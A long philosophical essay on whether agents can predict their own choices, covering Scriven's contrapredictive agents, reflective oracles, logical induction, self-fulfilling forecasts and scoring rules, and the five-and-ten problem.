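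For computer programs, we have to give up Prediction. The rebel is only *f* with an extra instruction to reverse the answer, so anyone with a working *f* can build the rebel and connect the two. When people think about time travel, they usually give up Rebellion and conclude that a traveller who goes back to kill his grandfather will somehow fail. Few people give up Co-implementation. Bob and the machine both exist, and it would be strange if the machine broke down every time the researchers tried to show him its prediction.

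The same agent can both forecast her choice and act against the forecast. Suppose Nora is playing matching pennies and forecasts that she will play heads, so she turns her penny to tails. If she then forecasts tails and reacts to that too, she will turn it back. If her final move is a reaction against a forecast, that forecast is wrong. But she may also stop reacting and notice that she is about to play tails, in which case her last forecast is right. As Askell points out, someone who can't help accurately predicting his act after he forms the intention and before he acts will never defy all his own predictions.

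The diagonal argument therefore applies only to forecasts that the agent uses in choosing. It doesn't rule out an accurate forecast that Nora keeps out of her decision. The argument also covers only forecasts that name a single act. A forecast that gives probabilities can sometimes remain correct after the agent learns it.

### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* traces the modern debate to two papers that the philosopher Karl Popper published in 1950. Popper argued that a predicting machine could not completely predict its own future, even in a world governed by classical physics. He relied partly on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. He thought a machine predicting its own future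 answers would meet a similar limit. This part of his argument is not very convincing, because a machine could answer every question of pure mathematics with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

Popper's more useful argument is that once a system learns about its predictor, its behaviour starts to depend on what the predictor does. The predictor then has to forecast its own behaviour to forecast the system's.

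The brain researcher Donald MacKay asked what happens when someone believes a forecast of his own choice. He supposed that the brain works like clockwork and that a computer can predict its behaviour from a full record of its state. Believing the prediction changes the person's brain, so it is no longer in the state the computer recorded. In Takács's version, a man named Peter reads a forecast of his own decision on a monitor. Reading it puts his brain in a new state, which calls for a new forecast, and so on.

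Reading a forecast changes something in Peter's brain, but it does not necessarily change his choice. If he reads that he will vote for the party he has always supported, he may well vote for it. Takács's conclusion that Peter can never predict his decision with certainty is therefore too strong.

Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) showed that an agent can defy a forecast without hearing it. Scriven calls an agent contrapredictive if it cares more about falsifying a prediction than about which option it gets. Suppose the concert is again worth $10 to Nora and the film $8, and surprising her friend is worth another $3. If her friend predicts the concert, the film is worth $11 to her, so she goes to the film. If he predicts the film, the concert is worth $13, so she goes to the concert. She defies either prediction whenever surprising him is worth more than the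 $2 difference between her options. If surprising him is worth only $1, the film is worth at most $9, and he can correctly predict the concert even if he tells her.

Suppose that her friend keeps his prediction secret, but Nora knows everything he knows and has time to work out what it implies. If it implies that she will go to the concert, she draws that conclusion too and goes to the film instead. So his information implies either a false prediction or none. According to Scriven, this is a worse problem for the forecaster than having to keep a prediction secret, because he cannot derive a correct one from his information.

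Nora could also avoid prediction by tossing a coin, but her friend would still be right half the time. She does better to reproduce his prediction and defy it, if she can. With *n* options and a value of *u* on surprise, Scriven puts the gain at *u*/*n*, which for Nora is $1.50. A third person who knows the friend's prediction can still predict her choice, because she has only two options and always takes the one her friend did not predict. She therefore cannot surprise both of them. Scriven notes that an agent with *n* options can falsify at most *n* − 1 predictors.

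Scriven also answers the charge that he merely assumes people can defy any prediction. Suppose a predictor announces "left" or "right" at random, and Scriven turns his head the other way. An omniscient psychologist would also have had to announce one of these words, so there is an even chance that Scriven has just defied the prediction she would have made. After ten rounds, the chance that the random announcements have never matched hers is less than one in a thousand.

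Scriven's result does not apply to people who have no wish to defy a prediction, such as a person with a compulsion. It also fails if the agent doesn't realise how much the predictor knows. Scriven advises a predictor with such hidden knowledge to save it for when a lot is at stake, because the agent will adjust once the predictor acts on it. When Nora forecasts herself, however, the forecaster and the agent share the same information, so she can't keep this advantage over herself.

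She also has to finish the forecast before she acts. Some of Scriven's critics, including David Lewis and Jane Richardson, thought the outcome of his example depended on who calculated faster. The predictor has to work out how the agent will respond to the prediction, while the agent has to work out the prediction, and both may run out of time.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

We can remove the race by fixing the time of the prediction. Takács, adapting an example from Richard Holton, describes a superintelligent predictor facing a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb. It knows every physical law and exactly how the box works, and it has all the computing power it needs. It must predict which bulb will light at noon by pressing a red or a blue button at 11:59. At noon, a simple circuit lights the bulb of the other colour. More speed wouldn't help the predictor, because the circuit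 has a minute to respond.

The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers, whose account Takács discusses, explain the failure by distinguishing a predictor inside the universe from one outside it. If *P* is the colour of the button and *A* is the colour of the bulb that lights, the circuit ensures that *A* = not *P*. A correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, so no value of *P* can be correct. An observer outside the universe makes a separate prediction, *P*\*, which has no effect on the box. She needs only *P*\* = *A*, which is always possible if the universe is deterministic, because its initial state and laws already fix *A*.

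Suppose the predictor inside the universe can't settle on an answer and presses red by default. The outside observer can foresee that the predictor will press red and the blue bulb will light, and the predictor may be able to foresee this too. But it still can't give the correct answer by pressing blue, because the circuit would then light the red bulb. So determinism implies that an outside observer with perfect information could predict everything, but not that anyone inside could.

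The difference usually has little practical effect. Oldenquist (1967) points out in *Self-Prediction* that an astronomer's prediction of a supernova doesn't influence the supernova. He adds that someone in a dungeon or on a distant planet could predict another person's decision with no chance of revealing the prediction in time.

Takács nevertheless concludes that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism", by which Takács means the view that everything is predictable from within the world. Most people use "determinism" for the weaker view that the past and the laws of nature fix the future. The paradox does not contradict this weaker view. The predictor fails because the circuit always obeys its laws.

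### Whether the halting problem is the cause

Victor Gijsbers argues that an outside predictor does not escape the paradox. According to Takács, who accepts his argument, Gijsbers points out that an outside predictor must also use some procedure to work out its predictions. If an agent inside the universe can carry out the same procedure, the agent can run it and do the opposite of the result. This is true even if the predictor has no body and never reveals its answer.

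Gijsbers traces the paradox to Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can always answer this correctly. If one could, we could write a second program that uses the first to check its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "it stops" and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". The construction of *g* has the same structure.

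In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2024), Rummens replies that Gijsbers has found one example in which undecidability matters but is wrong to think that it underlies every example. Syrakos also rejects the comparison with the halting problem, because that problem concerns an unlimited future, whereas the paradox of the two bulbs concerns a single event at noon. We can always find out what a program will do in its first million steps by running it. But if we simulate a man for a thousand years to find out whether he will ever say "abibliophobia", and he hasn't said it by then, he may still say it in the year 1001.

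Rummens and Syrakos are right that the paradox doesn't need an undecidable problem. Oldenquist describes a machine that reads a punched card and follows two rules. If the card predicts that the machine will do *x*, it does *y*, and if the card predicts *y*, it does *x*. Gijsbers and Scriven are also right that keeping a prediction secret doesn't guarantee that it will be correct, because an agent that can carry out the predictor's procedure in time can defy the result.

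### Whether the paradox only asks for the impossible

Syrakos thinks the paradox rests on an unreasonable instruction. He imagines a row of dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In the first slot, the block props up the last domino when the others fall against it. In the second, the block is out of the way and the last domino falls. Anyone who knows where the block is can predict what will happen. But the prediction is certain to be wrong if the predictor must put the block in the first slot to announce that the last domino will fall, and in the second to announce that it will stand.

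Without the word "predict", the instruction is to prop up the domino and have it fall, or to leave it unsupported and have it stand. Nobody would find it paradoxical that this is impossible. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that we can't predict something while acting to prove the prediction wrong. Dzhafarov, in his review of *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, disagrees with its main point. He describes a demon that tries to predict whether it will move in exactly one hour, knowing that it can go against any answer it reaches. The demon falls into what Dzhafarov calls "predictive paralysis", which he compares to the paradox of the liar who says that he is lying.

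Syrakos is right that the dominoes show nothing odd about determinism. But the man announces his prediction with the block only because an artificial rule makes him, whereas people often consider what they are likely to do before they decide. Oldenquist describes Jones, who predicts that he will take the easy way out of a difficulty, as usual, and then does the opposite to prove that he can do better. An agent can keep its forecasts of other people secret to avoid spoiling them, but it can't hide from itself a forecast that it consults in order to decide.

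### Simulating one's own simulating

A detailed self-simulation can fail even if the agent has no wish to defy it. Suppose a computer simulates a sealed room that contains the dominoes, a mechanical arm and the computer itself. The computer will use the arm to place the block according to its own prediction of the last domino. It calculates the state of the room moment by moment until the arm is due to move. To calculate the arm's movement, it needs its prediction of the last domino, but it hasn't made that prediction yet, so it can't continue.

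The computer could instead guess the result, continue from there and correct the guess later. If it guesses that the domino will fall, it finds that the arm will put the block in the first slot, so the domino will stand. If it then guesses that the domino will stand, it finds that it will fall, and its answers alternate forever. They alternate only because of the contrary rule. If we reverse the rule, so that predicting a fall makes the arm leave the domino unsupported, the guess "fall" confirms itself at once. Guessing can therefore help an agent past the point where its simulation stalls, but only if the agent doesn't act against its own forecast.

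Syrakos argues that complete self-prediction is impossible in either case. Suppose a computer could predict its own entire state at twice the speed it actually runs. After five seconds, it would have predicted its state at ten seconds. That state would include its prediction of itself at twenty seconds, which would include its prediction at forty seconds, and so on, so five seconds of work would reveal its whole future. Syrakos considers this impossible for any machine with a finite memory, unless the machine is idle. The computer would also run short of memory, since a complete self-model has to be as big as the whole machine, and a computer that controls an arm needs some of its memory to control it.

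These objections concern a forecast of every bit. Syrakos insists on this detail because a single bit can change what a program does next. But many bits may not affect the act being forecast, and a forecaster can leave those out. If Nora plays heads every time, she can predict her next move without representing the rest of her brain.

Oldenquist describes a related regress that concerns causes rather than memory. Suppose a woman knows that her circumstances will cause her to decide on the concert, unless something interferes. Her prediction might itself interfere, so she has to check that it won't. The check gives her new knowledge, which might interfere as well. However many causes she examines, she has not yet examined her latest conclusion, so she can never complete a prediction that takes account of every cause.

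The regress is a serious problem for someone whose choices respond to her own predictions. But a general rule might cover all the later steps. If the woman has good evidence that her predictions don't affect which concerts she chooses, she need not check each new thought separately. Oldenquist restricts his argument to predictions based on all the relevant causes, and allows that a person can still know what she will probably do.

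### The cost of knowing in advance

Even if Nora could simulate her decision accurately, the simulation might take too long to be useful. Lloyd considers agents that must each answer yes or no within *T* steps, where silence at the end counts as no. A program can forecast all these agents by running each one up to the limit and reporting the result. But Lloyd uses a version of the diagonal argument to show that no such program can always finish within *T* steps itself.

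Suppose a program could correctly forecast, within *T* steps, the decision of every agent that decides within *T* steps. We could then build an agent that runs the program on the agent's own description and reverses the answer, all within the same limit. The program would be wrong about this agent, which contradicts the assumption. Any general method that always gives the right answer must therefore sometimes take longer than the agent takes to decide. Lloyd adds that the reversed answers can be computed in a number of steps that grows no faster than *T*², which for a limit of a thousand steps would be on the order of a million.

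This also limits Gijsbers's argument. A predictor with enough extra time can be right about every agent that has to decide within *T* steps, because none of those agents has time to run the predictor's program and defy it. Such a predictor can exist inside the universe, without magic, as long as it doesn't reveal its answers. An agent forecasting itself doesn't have this extra time, since it must finish the forecast before it acts.

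Lloyd's proof shows that any method meant for all agents will be slow for some of them. He also draws a stronger conclusion about individuals, which the proof doesn't establish. He writes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself", and that a person can't know her decision beforehand without in effect simulating the whole process. Suppose Nora always weighs the concert against the film for an hour and always chooses the concert. A program that prints "concert" will forecast her correctly in an instant, though it will be useless for most other people.

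Whether typical agents allow such shortcuts is an open question. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, discuss Stephen Wolfram's idea that we can't predict some processes without following nearly every detail of them. Wolfram suspects that human decisions are among these processes. A planet's orbit is not, because Kepler's laws approximate it well without any account of the planet's molecules. Krumm and Müller conjecture that for most processes, a computer able to reproduce the results of every process has to go through some form of step-by-step simulation, however much time it has. Their example is a cook who chooses among thousands of breakfasts, sometimes because he remembers his late wife. To predict his choices, the computer would have to represent those memories. Krumm and Müller have not proved the conjecture, and they expect exceptions.

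Lloyd offers an exception from his own life. For years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife knew what he would order. He could have made the same forecast from his past orders, without simulating his deliberation.

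## Probabilistic forecasts that stay true once the agent knows them

An agent who wants to defy a forecast can falsify any forecast that names a single act, but a probabilistic forecast allows either act. Suppose Nora's friend tells her before a round of matching pennies that she will play heads with probability 0.6. She dislikes being predictable, so she plays heads with probability 0.54 instead. His forecast is slightly wrong, but a different number might have been exactly right even after she heard it.

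Let *q* be the forecast probability that Nora plays heads, and let *r*(*q*) be the probability that she plays heads after learning *q*. A fixed-point forecast is a value of *q* for which *r*(*q*) = *q*. Her friend can announce this forecast, and it will still be correct after she reacts.

At least one such forecast exists whenever *r* is continuous, which means roughly that a tiny change in the forecast never makes her behaviour jump. The difference *r*(*q*) − *q* is zero or positive at *q* = 0, because *r*(0) can't be below 0, and zero or negative at *q* = 1, because *r*(1) can't be above 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero. It therefore equals zero for at least one *q*, and that *q* is a correct forecast.

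For more than two acts, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to every continuous map from the set of probability distributions to itself. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces this use of the theorem to two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon. All three were replying to Oskar Morgenstern and others, who had argued that a public prediction of social events could not be correct.

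### Three ways of reacting to a forecast

The table gives the probability that Nora plays heads after hearing various forecasts, for three versions of her character.

| Forecast of heads | Mildly contrary | Strictly contrary | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.9 |

The mildly contrary Nora follows the rule *r*(*q*) = 0.9 − 0.6*q*, so the fixed-point forecast, where *r*(*q*) = *q*, is 0.5625. Her friend can find it without knowing the rule if he can observe how often she plays heads over many rounds and use that frequency as his next forecast. If he starts with 0.5, she plays heads with probability 0.6, and his next forecasts are 0.6, 0.54, 0.576 and 0.5544, each closer to 0.5625 than the one before. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions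 with proper scoring rules*, point out that there is only one fixed point if behaviour always changes by at most some fixed fraction, below 1, of the change in the forecast. For Nora, this fraction is 0.6.

The strictly contrary Nora plays heads exactly when *q* is below 0.5, like Askell's Bob, who does whatever he hears he is unlikely to do. She plays heads with probability 0 or 1, so only those two forecasts could be correct. But she plays heads if the forecast is 0 and tails if it is 1, so no forecast is correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls such cases self-defeating prophecies.

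The trouble comes from the jump at 0.5. Suppose instead that her probability of heads falls in a straight line from 1 at a forecast of 0.49 to 0 at a forecast of 0.51. Her reaction is now continuous, and 0.5 is a correct forecast. But her friend has to be very precise. If he says 0.501, she plays heads with probability 0.45, and if he then announces 0.45, she plays heads every time. A correct forecast always exists when her reaction is continuous, but trial and error may not find it.

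The compliant Nora plays heads with probability 0.1 if *q* is below 0.5, and with probability 0.9 otherwise. Her reaction jumps in this case too, but forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both correct. She plays heads nine times as often if her friend announces 0.9, so his choice between the two correct forecasts largely determines what she does.

### Reflective oracles

The strictly contrary Nora defeats any number her friend announces. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoid this problem by replacing the number with a yes-or-no answer that can be random. Their reflective oracle is an imaginary device that takes a program *M* and a fraction *p*, and answers the question "Is the probability that *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The program may consult the same oracle while it runs, even about itself. Writing *O*(*M*, *p*) = 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", Fallenstein and colleagues require two things:

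1. If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 1 with certainty.
2. If *M* outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. Each answer is independent of earlier ones, even when the question is repeated.

Suppose Nora is a program that outputs 1 for heads. She asks the oracle whether her own probability of heads is greater than 0.5, then plays tails if it answers "yes" and heads if it answers "no". In symbols, *M* outputs 1 − *O*(*M*, 0.5). Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so that she plays heads with probability 1 − *x*. There are three possibilities:

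- If 1 − *x* is greater than 0.5, the oracle must always answer "yes". Then *x* is 1 and she never plays heads, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − *x* is less than 0.5, the oracle must always answer "no". Then *x* is 0 and she always plays heads, which is again a contradiction.
- If 1 − *x* is exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer at random. It answers "yes" half the time, she plays heads half the time, and both conditions hold.

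The same reasoning works for other thresholds. If she asks whether her probability of heads is greater than 0.7, the oracle has to answer "yes" 30% of the time, and she plays heads 70% of the time.

The oracle's answer has to be random because Nora's rule is deterministic. If the oracle always gave the same answer to her question, she would always do the opposite and the answer would be wrong. Giving her a coin would not help, since a contrary agent can choose not to flip it. But she can't ignore the oracle's answer without giving up her contrariness, so a random answer makes her move random too.

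She might try to get round this by first finding out her exact probability. She can ask the oracle whether it is greater than 0.25, then whether it is greater than 0.75, and keep narrowing the range. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use this kind of search to estimate a program's probabilities to any precision. However, the oracle may answer at random when the threshold in the question equals the probability, so the search never proves that the probability is exactly 0.5 rather than slightly above or below it. A program therefore can't learn its exact probability and act against it.

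When Nora consults the oracle, the probability that she will play heads is 0.5 until it answers. Once she hears "no", she is certain to play heads, and anyone who overheard the answer could predict her move. So the oracle gives her a less informative answer, not the fixed-point forecast that the strictly contrary Nora lacks.

A consistent answer is easy to find for one contrary program but much harder to find for every program at once, because programs can query the oracle about one another in circles. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy both conditions for every fraction and every program that is sure to stop and output 0 or 1. They also prove that we can fix the oracle's answers to some questions however we like and still find answers to the rest that satisfy the conditions.

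The theorem allows more than one such oracle. Suppose a compliant program asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 1 on "yes" and 0 on "no". An oracle is right about this program if it always answers "yes", always answers "no", or answers "yes" half the time. The program's output therefore depends on which oracle it consults. In games, different reflective oracles can likewise lead the players to different Nash equilibria.

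### What it would take to build one

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that the original proof gives no method for constructing a reflective oracle, and they supply one for a version that also covers programs that may never stop. Their procedure lists all possible questions in order and, at stage *k*, assigns provisional probabilities to the answers to the first *k*, in steps of 1/2*ᵏ*. It then runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps to check that the answers don't break the oracle's conditions. It moves to the next stage if they pass, and goes back to change earlier answers if no extension of the current ones passes.

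Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the procedure returns to any given stage only finitely many times, and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. This makes the oracle limit-computable. Someone running the procedure can read off an answer at any time, and it will be close to the right one if the procedure has run for long enough, but she has no general way of knowing how long is enough. By contrast, someone computing the square root of two can know when she has ten correct digits.

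No program can remove this uncertainty, because the diagonal argument would then apply to it. The proof is adapted from one by Leike and colleagues. If a program could compute, to within one third, the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to any given question, a contrary program could use it to estimate that probability for the question "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than 0.5?" The contrary program would output 0 if the estimate is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Because it uses no randomness, the oracle must answer the question about it with certainty. The estimate therefore reveals the oracle's answer, and the program makes that answer false by doing the opposite.

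Reflective oracles therefore show that perfect reasoners could forecast themselves and one another without contradiction, but they are much less useful for designing a machine that has to forecast its own move by a deadline.

### Prices for sentences about those same prices

A reasoner that we can program faces a similar problem when it forecasts its own forecasts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it computes more. The algorithm treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. It simulates traders who buy and sell these shares, and sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

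For each day *n*, the market trades shares in the sentence "The price of this sentence on day *n* will be below 80 cents." If the price is 79 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, but at 81 cents the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. Pricing these shares is difficult for the same reason that it is difficult for a friend to forecast Nora's choice if she plays heads exactly when he puts the probability of heads below 0.8.

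Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day *n* approaches 80 cents as *n* grows. Traders could profit by buying if the price were regularly noticeably lower, or by selling if it were regularly noticeably higher. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner and asks her how likely this claim is: "You will give this claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow morning." If she becomes confident that the claim is true, she has reason to doubt it, and if she becomes confident that it is false, she has reason to believe it. Her probability should end up so close to 80% that she can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below that number.

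The price on a given day is still a definite number, so that day's sentence is either true or false, and anyone who computes the price precisely enough can find out which. The price of about 80 cents is therefore not a fixed-point forecast for a single day, just as no forecast was correct for the strictly contrary Nora. However, no efficient method can find a consistent bias in the algorithm's prices. Over time, the proportion of these sentences that have turned out true keeps returning to about 80%.

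The algorithm can do this because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader may buy a share at 79.999 cents and sell one at 80, but its orders must pass through every amount in between, so at some price between the two it doesn't trade. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees that there are prices at which the traders' combined orders can't make a profit, whatever turns out to be true. The algorithm tries fractions until it finds prices close enough to these. Unlike the search for a reflective oracle, this search ends each day with an answer the algorithm can check.

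The algorithm also learns to forecast its own prices, though only approximately. For example, a series of statements might each say that a certain price will be between 60 and 80 cents on a certain day. On that day, the algorithm gives the statement a probability near 1 if the price is inside the range by more than a small margin, and near 0 if it is outside by more than that margin. The margin shrinks towards zero as the days go by, but the probability has no guarantee when the price is within the margin of either end of the range.

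The same limit applies when the algorithm reasons about its own future probabilities. Suppose a sentence states that its own price on some later day will be below 50 cents. Given that the later price is exactly 50 cents, the algorithm assigns the sentence a very low probability, because that price makes it false. Given that the price is extremely close to 50 cents, it assigns about 0.5. So the algorithm treats its future probabilities as a guide to the truth, except where an exact figure alone determines whether the sentence is true.

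Both constructions suggest that an agent can know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but can't always know which side of a threshold they fall on if its behaviour depends on that. For most purposes this is a small drawback. A bigger drawback of logical induction is that its guarantees apply only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that convergence may take a very long time.

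### Why accuracy does not choose between self-fulfilling forecasts

The compliant Nora's friend may want only to be accurate, but forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both perfectly accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and a prediction that a run is likely leads more readers to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability *p*, the actual probability of a run is

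*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The product is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each is a fixed point. The expected squared error of a correct forecast is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.24 for 0.6. A newspaper that chose among the correct forecasts by expected squared error would have no reason to prefer forecasting the bank's probable rescue to forecasting its probable collapse.

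When the scores differ, the forecast that makes Nora more predictable scores better. Suppose the compliant Nora plays heads with probability 0.3, rather than 0.1, after a low forecast. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 are now both correct, but their expected log losses are 0.881 and 0.469 bits. A friend who is paid according to his score will therefore say 0.9, whether or not heads is good for her.

An incorrect forecast can even have the best expected score. If the friend of the mildly contrary Nora announces the correct probability of heads, 0.5625, his expected squared error is about 0.2461. If he announces 0.545, she plays heads with probability 0.573, and his expected squared error falls to about 0.2455. Understating the probability makes her slightly more predictable, which reduces his expected error by more than the inaccuracy increases it. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on the assumption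 that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but here it does.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps where some outcome gets probability zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the distribution it brought about. With two outcomes, they can design scoring rules that keep this gap as small as they like, provided there is a limit on how strongly outcomes respond to the forecast. But under such rules the reward for accuracy varies enormously with the probability, perhaps from millions of dollars near two thirds to a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

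They suggest an alternative in which the forecaster takes people's latest behaviour as given, forecasts it, sees how they react and repeats. If this process settles, it settles at a fixed point that nobody has picked to improve a score. But which fixed point it reaches can depend on the first forecast. If the newspaper starts at 0.5, the actual probability of a run is 0.476, and further revisions lower the forecast towards 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, the actual probability is 0.718, and further revisions raise the forecast towards 0.9.

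A forecaster can drift to a fixed point like this without looking for one, and chance in the early rounds can decide which one she approaches. Suppose the compliant Nora forecasts herself from a tally of her past moves and checks it before every round. If she has played heads in four of her first ten rounds, her forecast is 0.4, so she plays heads with probability 0.1 from then on, and the tally will probably sink towards 0.1. If she has played heads in six of the ten, it will probably climb towards 0.9.

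Abram Demski describes this kind of drift in the comments on John_Maxwell's post *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), about an imaginary machine that predicts whatever people ask it about. If someone often does what the machine predicts, its predictions make his behaviour more regular and so easier to predict. John_Maxwell objects that the machine can't select a forecast for being self-fulfilling, because it doesn't know what it will predict until it has finished predicting. Demski replies that it may still have a good guess. The objection has some force against deliberate selection but none against drift, because Nora's tally uses only what she did in earlier rounds.

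Heitzig argues that any rule a forecaster uses to pick one of several fixed points gives it some power over the outcome. In his example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all fixed points, since each would be accurate once read, though 0.8 is unstable. Heitzig rejects the alternative of forecasting the chance of success if nobody read the answer, because the founder will read it.

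Heitzig proposes that the forecaster report a set of probabilities. A reader may act on any part of the set, so Heitzig requires it to contain exactly the values that could come true if she did. The forecaster must report the smallest such set, and he proves that there always is one. Suppose the compliant Nora plays heads with probability 0.6 if she hears no forecast, and reacts to a set as she would to its highest member. The set must include 0.6, because she may ignore the report. If she acts on 0.6, she plays heads with probability 0.9, so the set must include 0.9 too. Acting on 0.9, or on both figures, again gives 0.9, so the report is {0.6, 0.9}.

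This takes away her friend's discretion, but it makes the result depend on what Nora would do without a forecast. If that probability is 0.1, the report is just {0.1}, although a forecast of 0.9 would also come true. Heitzig acknowledges that his smallest set can omit self-fulfilling forecasts and offers a variant that includes them all, which in this case gives {0.1, 0.9}. That describes Nora's situation fairly, but if she is forecasting herself, she still has to decide which of the two to act on.

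### Defining actions by their self-fulfilling beliefs

When an agent forecasts its own behavior, choosing a self-fulfilling forecast starts to look like choosing an act, much as Joyce's account of deliberation suggests. A 2026 proposal, meant mainly for language models, treats the two as the same by definition. It describes an agent as a system that predicts the world and is connected to something that can act on it, such as a body. The agent's actions are the beliefs that become more likely to be true because it holds them. For example, "I will pick up that glass of water" is an action if the agent picks up the glass whenever it believes it will.

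The definition covers too much. If believing that I will pick up the glass leads me to drink, then "I will no longer be thirsty" also becomes more likely when I believe it, but it describes a consequence of an action rather than an action. To exclude such consequences, the proposal keeps only a minimal set of self-fulfilling beliefs, through which the agent exerts the rest of its influence on the world. It is less clear how this would exclude blushing. Someone who believes she is about to blush may well blush because of that belief, but she doesn't do it on purpose.

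The definition also leaves out some clear cases of action. The more strongly the mildly contrary Nora expects to play heads, the less likely she is to play heads, and the same is true of tails. Neither move would then count as her action, although she turns the penny deliberately. A defender could answer that just before she moves, she forms a last belief about her move that she doesn't react against, and that this belief is the action. But the defender then has to distinguish that belief from her earlier forecasts, and the obvious way is to call it her intention.

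## How a prediction of one's own act affects the choice

A forecast can stay correct after the agent learns it and still lead her to choose badly. Suppose Nora can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and she cares only about the money. She is certain, correctly, that she will take the ten. But to compare the bills, she also has to consider what would happen if she took the five, which she is certain she won't do.

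People manage this easily. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who thinks about herself too carefully and decides that she would have to be blind to take $5 instead of $10. This absurd belief does no harm, because she still takes the $10. An equally absurd belief about taking the $10 would do harm if she were about to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that gets into this harmful position by valid reasoning.

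### The five-and-ten problem

The program's premises include its own instructions and the fact that it will keep whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "If I take the 5, I get *x* dollars, and if I take the 10, I get *y* dollars", where *x* is greater than *y*. It takes the 5 if it finds such a proof and the 10 otherwise.

With enough time, the program always finds such a proof, though we would expect it not to. In formal logic, an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the program doesn't take the 10, every sentence that begins "if the program takes the 10" is true, whatever comes next. Let *S* be the sentence "If the program takes the 5, it gets $5, and if it takes the 10, it gets nothing."

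1. Suppose *S* has a proof. The program will eventually find it and take the 5.
2. The program then gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Therefore, if *S* is provable, *S* is true. The program can prove this itself, because it knows its own instructions.
4. According to Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*.
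5. So the program can prove *S*. It finds the proof and takes the 5.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if this sentence is provable in the system, then it is true" only for sentences that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because we might expect any trustworthy system to be able to prove that whatever it proves is true.

*S* is true, so the program has made no logical error, but it wrongly treats *S* as information about what the 10 is worth. The second half of *S* is true only because the program won't take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof of a statement like *S* spurious. More computing time doesn't help, since it only gives the program longer to find the proof.

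These instructions favour the 5 slightly, because the program takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 if it doesn't. A fairer program would look for any proof of what the two bills pay, starting with the shortest, and take the better bill. Here it would take the 10, because very short proofs show that each bill pays its face value. But if a long calculation determines the payoffs, a genuine proof has to follow that calculation while a spurious one can skip it, so the spurious proof may be shorter.

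### Certainty and near-certainty

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If Nora is certain that she won't take the five, her probability of taking it is 0. The probability that she gets $5, given that she takes the five, is then

*P*(gets $5 and takes the five)/*P*(takes the five) = 0/0,

which is undefined. She could take conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek and others prefer, and assign a value directly. But nothing would ensure that the value was sensible.

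This never happens according to the weak thesis Rabinowicz describes, because an agent who is still deliberating gives none of her options a probability of 0. That may be true of people, but a program that can work out its own output may become certain of it before it has finished comparing its options.

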